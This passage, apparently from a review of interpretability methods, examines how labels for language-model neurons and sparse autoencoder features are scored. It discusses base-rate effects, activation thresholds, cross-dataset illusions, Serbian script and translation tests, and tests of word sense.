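Unlike a regular-expression search, a language model can misinterpret the pattern or the passage, so the score reflects the model's errors as well as the pattern's. The prompt's instructions also affect the score. In the fuzzing test, whose original prompt appears in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024), one wrongly marked token makes the whole example wrong. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) concludes that choices in the scoring pipeline dominate the variance of such scores.

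Having the same model write and judge the patterns can also hide mistakes. One semantic regex, `[:field musician:]`, describes a feature that is active on names such as "Taylor Swift". A human reader would expect it to match "guitarist" as well. If GPT-4o mini interprets the field as a list of names both when writing the pattern and when judging it, the pattern scores well even though it misleads people.

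The detection score is also insensitive to false matches on rare features. It averages the accuracy on 50 activating and 50 random passages, so a judging model that accepts 80 percent of the activating passages and wrongly accepts 2 percent of the random ones scores 0.89. But if the feature is active in one passage in a thousand, only about 4 percent of the passages the model accepts in ordinary text would activate it. This type of score, called balanced accuracy, failed Oikarinen and colleagues' check for labels that are too broad.

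Some of these errors are avoidable. Huang and colleagues checked their generated sentences by hand and found over 95 percent valid. Most of the mistakes were on descriptions about spelling, and for those they used a program with regular expressions instead. Semantic regexes could be handled in a similar way: a program would match the symbols, and a language model would judge only the fields and contexts. A person would then only need to check a sample of the language model's decisions.

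### Patterns fitted to strong activations

Foote and colleagues built and tested their graphs on a neuron's strongest activations. *Semantic Regexes* also writes its patterns from the top ten examples, but tests them on passages from all activation levels.

The difference can be large. For the neuron whose activations on months and other tokens ranged from 0 to 3, the strongest activations suggest the pattern "months", since 60 of the 63 tokens at level 3 are months.

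| Neuron counts as active at | Active tokens | Of these, months | Pattern's recall | Pattern's precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63 | 60 | 0.95 | 0.30 |
| 2 or more | 203 | 140 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| 1 or more | 1,243 | 180 | 0.14 | 0.90 |

At the highest threshold, the pattern accounts for nearly everything that activates the neuron. When weak activations also count, it accounts for only a seventh, but its precision is higher because the neuron is at least weakly active on most months. A study that reports only one of these rows could therefore make the pattern look too broad, about right or far too narrow.

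*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* reduces this problem by building each graph from up to 16 randomly chosen nonzero activations and measuring recall on another 16. Weak activations then affect both the pattern and its score. But a random sample may contain few strong activations, so reporting the scores separately for each activation level would be sensible.

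## The same unit tested on other texts and scripts

A unit can pass a test on held-out text from one source and still respond to something else in novels, program code or another language. Oikarinen and colleagues list four choices that go into any score: the test text, the metric, the source of the labels, and whether to score tokens or whole passages. Changing the text can change a unit's precision, the concept it seems to detect, or both.

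### One neuron, four datasets

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) used sentences from Quora questions, a question-answering dataset, Wikipedia and a collection of books. They treated each coordinate of BERT's final-layer vector at the marker that precedes every text as a neuron, so each neuron had one activation per sentence. They studied 25 neurons and 33 random directions, which are arbitrary mixtures of neurons. Two annotators read each set of top-activating sentences and noted any pattern.

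A neuron often seemed to encode a single, simple concept within one dataset but a different concept in another. The annotators found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron. The same illusion appeared with the random directions, so a readable pattern among the top sentences is poor evidence that a neuron has a special role.

Bolukbasi and colleagues give three explanations. Each dataset covers only a narrow range of possible English sentences. BERT gives similar sentences similar vectors, so the sentences furthest along any direction tend to have nearby vectors and resemble each other. Finally, annotators sometimes see patterns that aren't there.

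Suppose the Wikipedia sentences furthest along some direction are about football seasons. The books contain hardly any such sentences, so the furthest ones there might be about train journeys. An annotator would label the direction "football" based on Wikipedia and "travel" based on the books, although it may encode neither.

The study doesn't show that every neuron behaves this way. It looked only at the strongest activations, and its neurons were coordinates of a layer's output, not hidden MLP neurons. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that neurons associated with one particular next token may avoid the illusion because they are more likely to behave consistently across contexts. Each of its sets of top-activating prompts came from at least two parts of the Pile, a large and varied text collection. This is a weak test, since a set would pass even if all but one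 of its prompts came from the same part. The paper accepts that the illusion could still occur if a neuron reached its maximum activation in only one kind of text.

### Separating the corpus from the unit

Because precision depends on the base rate, a unit with a recall of 0.6 and a false-positive rate of 0.0005 in every text still scores very differently from one text to the next:

| Concept's share of the tokens | Precision |
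|---|---|
| 1 percent | 0.92 |
| 0.1 percent | 0.55 |
| 0.01 percent | 0.11 |

A researcher can use these figures to check whether a unit behaves differently in a second text. Suppose it scores 0.92 in news articles, where the concept makes up 1 percent of tokens, and 0.20 in novels, where it makes up 0.1 percent. The lower base rate alone would reduce the score only to 0.55. If recall is still 0.6, the false-positive rate in the novels must be about 0.0024, nearly five times as high as before. Something other than the concept activates the unit more often in the novels, perhaps characters named April and June.

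Recall can also change between texts. If a code is active on every month name that follows a preposition and on no other month name, its recall might be 0.6 in encyclopedia articles and 0.05 in a timetable, even though it follows the same rule in both. Reporting recall and the false-positive rate for each text would show such changes, which a single precision figure can't.

The ranking of two units can also reverse. If a neuron's false alarms are mostly in biographies and a code's are mostly in software manuals, the code will do better on Wikipedia and the neuron may do better on the manuals. Tamkin and colleagues trained their codebooks on Wikipedia articles, so it would be useful to repeat their comparison on a very different kind of text.

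### The same sentence in two alphabets

Serbian speakers use both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets, and a program can convert one into the other letter by letter, so researchers can change a sentence's script while keeping its wording and meaning. Two studies from 2026 used this conversion to test sparse autoencoder features rather than neurons. Both measured the overlap between the features that two sentences activate (the number of shared features divided by the number active for either sentence).

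Karne (2026), in *One Language, Two Scripts*, used 30 sentences, a paraphrase of each and unrelated sentences, all in English and in both Serbian scripts. The models were five versions of Gemma 3, with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. On average, the same Serbian sentence in two scripts had an overlap of 0.58, compared with 0.28 for unrelated sentences. The average hides a large effect of model size:

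| Serbian sentences compared | 270M | 1B | 4B | 12B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same sentence, different script | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| Paraphrase, both in Latin script | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Latin original, Cyrillic paraphrase | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| Latin original, unrelated Cyrillic sentence | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.21 |

Changing the script altered the features more than rewording the sentence did in the smallest model, but less in models with 4 billion parameters or more. The exact figures are uncertain because the test used only 30 sentences, which were translated by machine and checked by a language model.

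The second study, Karne (2026), *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, used 300 professionally translated sentences and had native speakers check and correct the paraphrases. It also added Russian, which shares the Cyrillic alphabet with Serbian, to vary the language while keeping the script the same. The main model was Gemma 3 27B. The last column shows how many features two texts would share if each text activated 22 features, about the average at one middle layer.

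| What changes | Sentences compared | Mean overlap | Shared features, out of 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Script | Serbian Cyrillic and Serbian Latin | 0.73 | 19 |
| Wording | English and English paraphrase | 0.63 | 17 |
| Language | Serbian Cyrillic and Russian | 0.50 | 15 |
| Script, language and wording | English and Russian paraphrase | 0.39 | 12 |
| All of these and the meaning | English and unrelated Russian | 0.13 | 5 |

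The overlap of 0.39 is good evidence that many features respond to meaning, because the English sentence and the Russian paraphrase have little in common besides their meaning. The pattern was similar in two smaller Gemma models and in Llama 3.1 8B, although Llama's overlap between the two Serbian scripts was only 0.48.

Both studies looked only at the features active on a sentence's last token, which is probably a full stop in most cases. They therefore measure what the model retains at the end of a sentence, not whether a feature active on the English word "August" is also active on the Serbian word for it.

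### Labels that fail in Serbian

An overlap between large sets can hide failures of individual features. In the second study, Karne selected features that were active for both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase, and whose automatically written label described a topic or meaning. The table shows how often these features were inactive for other versions of the same sentence:

| Layer | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic |
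|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% |

The gap between Serbian and the other two languages is partly due to the selection, since features were included only if they were active in both English and Russian. The comparison between the two Serbian scripts is fairer. If anything, selecting features that are active in Russian should favour Cyrillic, yet in the deeper layers the features failed to activate on Cyrillic sentences more often than on Latin ones. Karne suggests that Serbian Cyrillic is rarer in the training data, which fits the results but has not been tested.

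For example, a feature labelled "mice" was active for the English, Russian and Latin-script Serbian versions of a sentence about diabetic mice, but inactive for the Cyrillic Serbian version. Other misses are less clear. Karne read 60 misses and found the labelled concept in only 58 percent of the sentences, including partial cases. In the rest, the feature had been active in English and Russian for some other reason, so its inactivity in Serbian doesn't count against the label. A feature might also respond to the Cyrillic word for "mice" mid-sentence and be inactive by the end.

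### Neurons that follow the script

Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, tested hidden MLP neurons and sparse autoencoder features in Llama and Gemma models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. They measured how often each unit was active in each language and selected the units whose activity was concentrated in one or a few languages. They then used a program to rewrite text in languages such as Hindi and Chinese in Latin letters, and repeated the selection.

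The units selected for a language in its own script were mostly different from those selected for the same language in Latin letters, with an overlap typically below 0.3. The units for the Latin-letter text also had close to zero overlap with the English units. Shuffling the words within each sentence had much less effect, and for languages with distinctive scripts, the overlap with the original units often exceeded 0.7. These units seem to depend more on which characters and words occur than on how the words form a sentence.

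This result is compatible with the Serbian one. Verma and colleagues selected units that tell languages apart, which is easy to do from letters, whereas Karne compared all the features active at the end of a sentence. The rewritten text may also be unlike the models' training data, while Serbian speakers use both alphabets. Still, Verma and colleagues' result means that a neuron found by searching ordinary Hindi text may detect only Hindi in its usual script. That would matter less for the Arabic feature that Bricken and colleagues studied, because they claimed only that it detects the script.

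### Why a regular expression prefers a spelling detector

A regular expression matches spelling, so high precision against it doesn't show whether a unit detects a meaning or just the usual spelling of that meaning. Suppose a text mentions months 1,030 times, 980 times by their full names and 50 times in other forms, such as "Sept." or "8/12". A pattern for the full names also matches 20 words that aren't months, such as the verb "may". A unit that is active only on months, and on every month in any form, has a precision of about 95% against this pattern. A unit that is active on exactly the strings the pattern matches has a precision of 100%.

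| | Meaning detector | Spelling detector |
|---|---|---|
| Precision against the pattern | 980/1,030 = 0.95 | 1,000/1,000 = 1.00 |
| Recall against the pattern | 980/1,000 = 0.98 | 1,000/1,000 = 1.00 |
| Active on the 20 wrong matches | 0 | 20 |
| Active on the 50 other forms | 50 | 0 |

The spelling detector gets the higher score on both measures. The last two rows separate the units completely, but they cover only 70 tokens, so a researcher has to collect such cases deliberately.

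### Matches with the wrong sense

The simplest test keeps the spelling and changes the meaning. To test a unit that seems to respond to month names, a researcher could collect 200 uses of "may", "march" and "august" that don't refer to months, and compare the unit's activity on them with its activity on uses that do. Both groups should be capitalised the same way, or a difference in activity could be due to capitalisation alone.

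*Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2025) presents a larger test of this kind for features of GPT-2 small. It has 1,112 pairs of sentences that share a word. The word has a different meaning in each sentence in half of the pairs, such as "space" in a sentence about astronauts and in one about a gap between teeth, and the same meaning in the rest. The test checks whether the word's most active feature is the same in both sentences.

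The choice of score matters here too. If each word had the same top feature whatever its meaning, the features would pass all 556 same-meaning pairs and fail all 556 different-meaning pairs. F1 would still be 0.67, but specificity, the share of different-meaning pairs with different top features, would be 0. Minegishi and colleagues found that specificity generally rose in deeper layers and was higher for features from attention blocks than from MLP blocks. A search that includes early layers may therefore find many features that detect a word's spelling rather than its meaning.

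### Inserted words, paraphrases and translations

For a more abstract concept, one can test a unit by inserting words typical of the concept into text that lacks it. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, did this with features that were much more active on step-by-step reasoning than on other text. They took a few of the words or short phrases that most activated each feature and inserted them into text without reasoning. Across 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, this activated between 45 and 90 percent of the features.

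Those percentages may be somewhat high, because Ma and colleagues tried several ways of inserting the words and classified each feature by the strongest effect. The method also works less well for months. Inserting "August" into a sentence usually adds a reference to a month as well as the word's spelling, so a feature that detects either one would respond.

Ma and colleagues had a language model search for counterexamples for the features that passed the insertion test. The model wrote non-reasoning text that activated a feature, and paraphrases of real reasoning that didn't. No feature they examined met all their criteria for tracking reasoning. This search is a severe test, but it doesn't show how often a feature fails on ordinary paraphrases. Measuring that would require a random sample of paraphrases.

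Paraphrasing a single word raises another problem, because it isn't clear which token in a phrase like "the month after July" should activate a detector of August. A researcher could take the highest activation anywhere in the phrase and compare it with the highest in phrases of the same length, such as "the month after March". To test for months in general, the researcher could use "the day after Monday" as the comparison and replace "July" in the first phrase with a description, so that the first phrase contains no month name.

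Translation changes the spelling more thoroughly, but a unit can fail this test because the model handles the other language poorly. The researcher should first check that the model can use the translated text, for example by having it complete a list of months. If the model passes and the unit stays inactive, the unit may still be an excellent detector of English month names, but its label has to specify English.

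Applying these tests to the codebook comparison would take little computation, since each expression has one code and one best neuron. But the search chose that neuron by its score against a spelling, and a neuron that detects the meaning could have ranked a few places lower. The tests should therefore also cover the next-best neurons.
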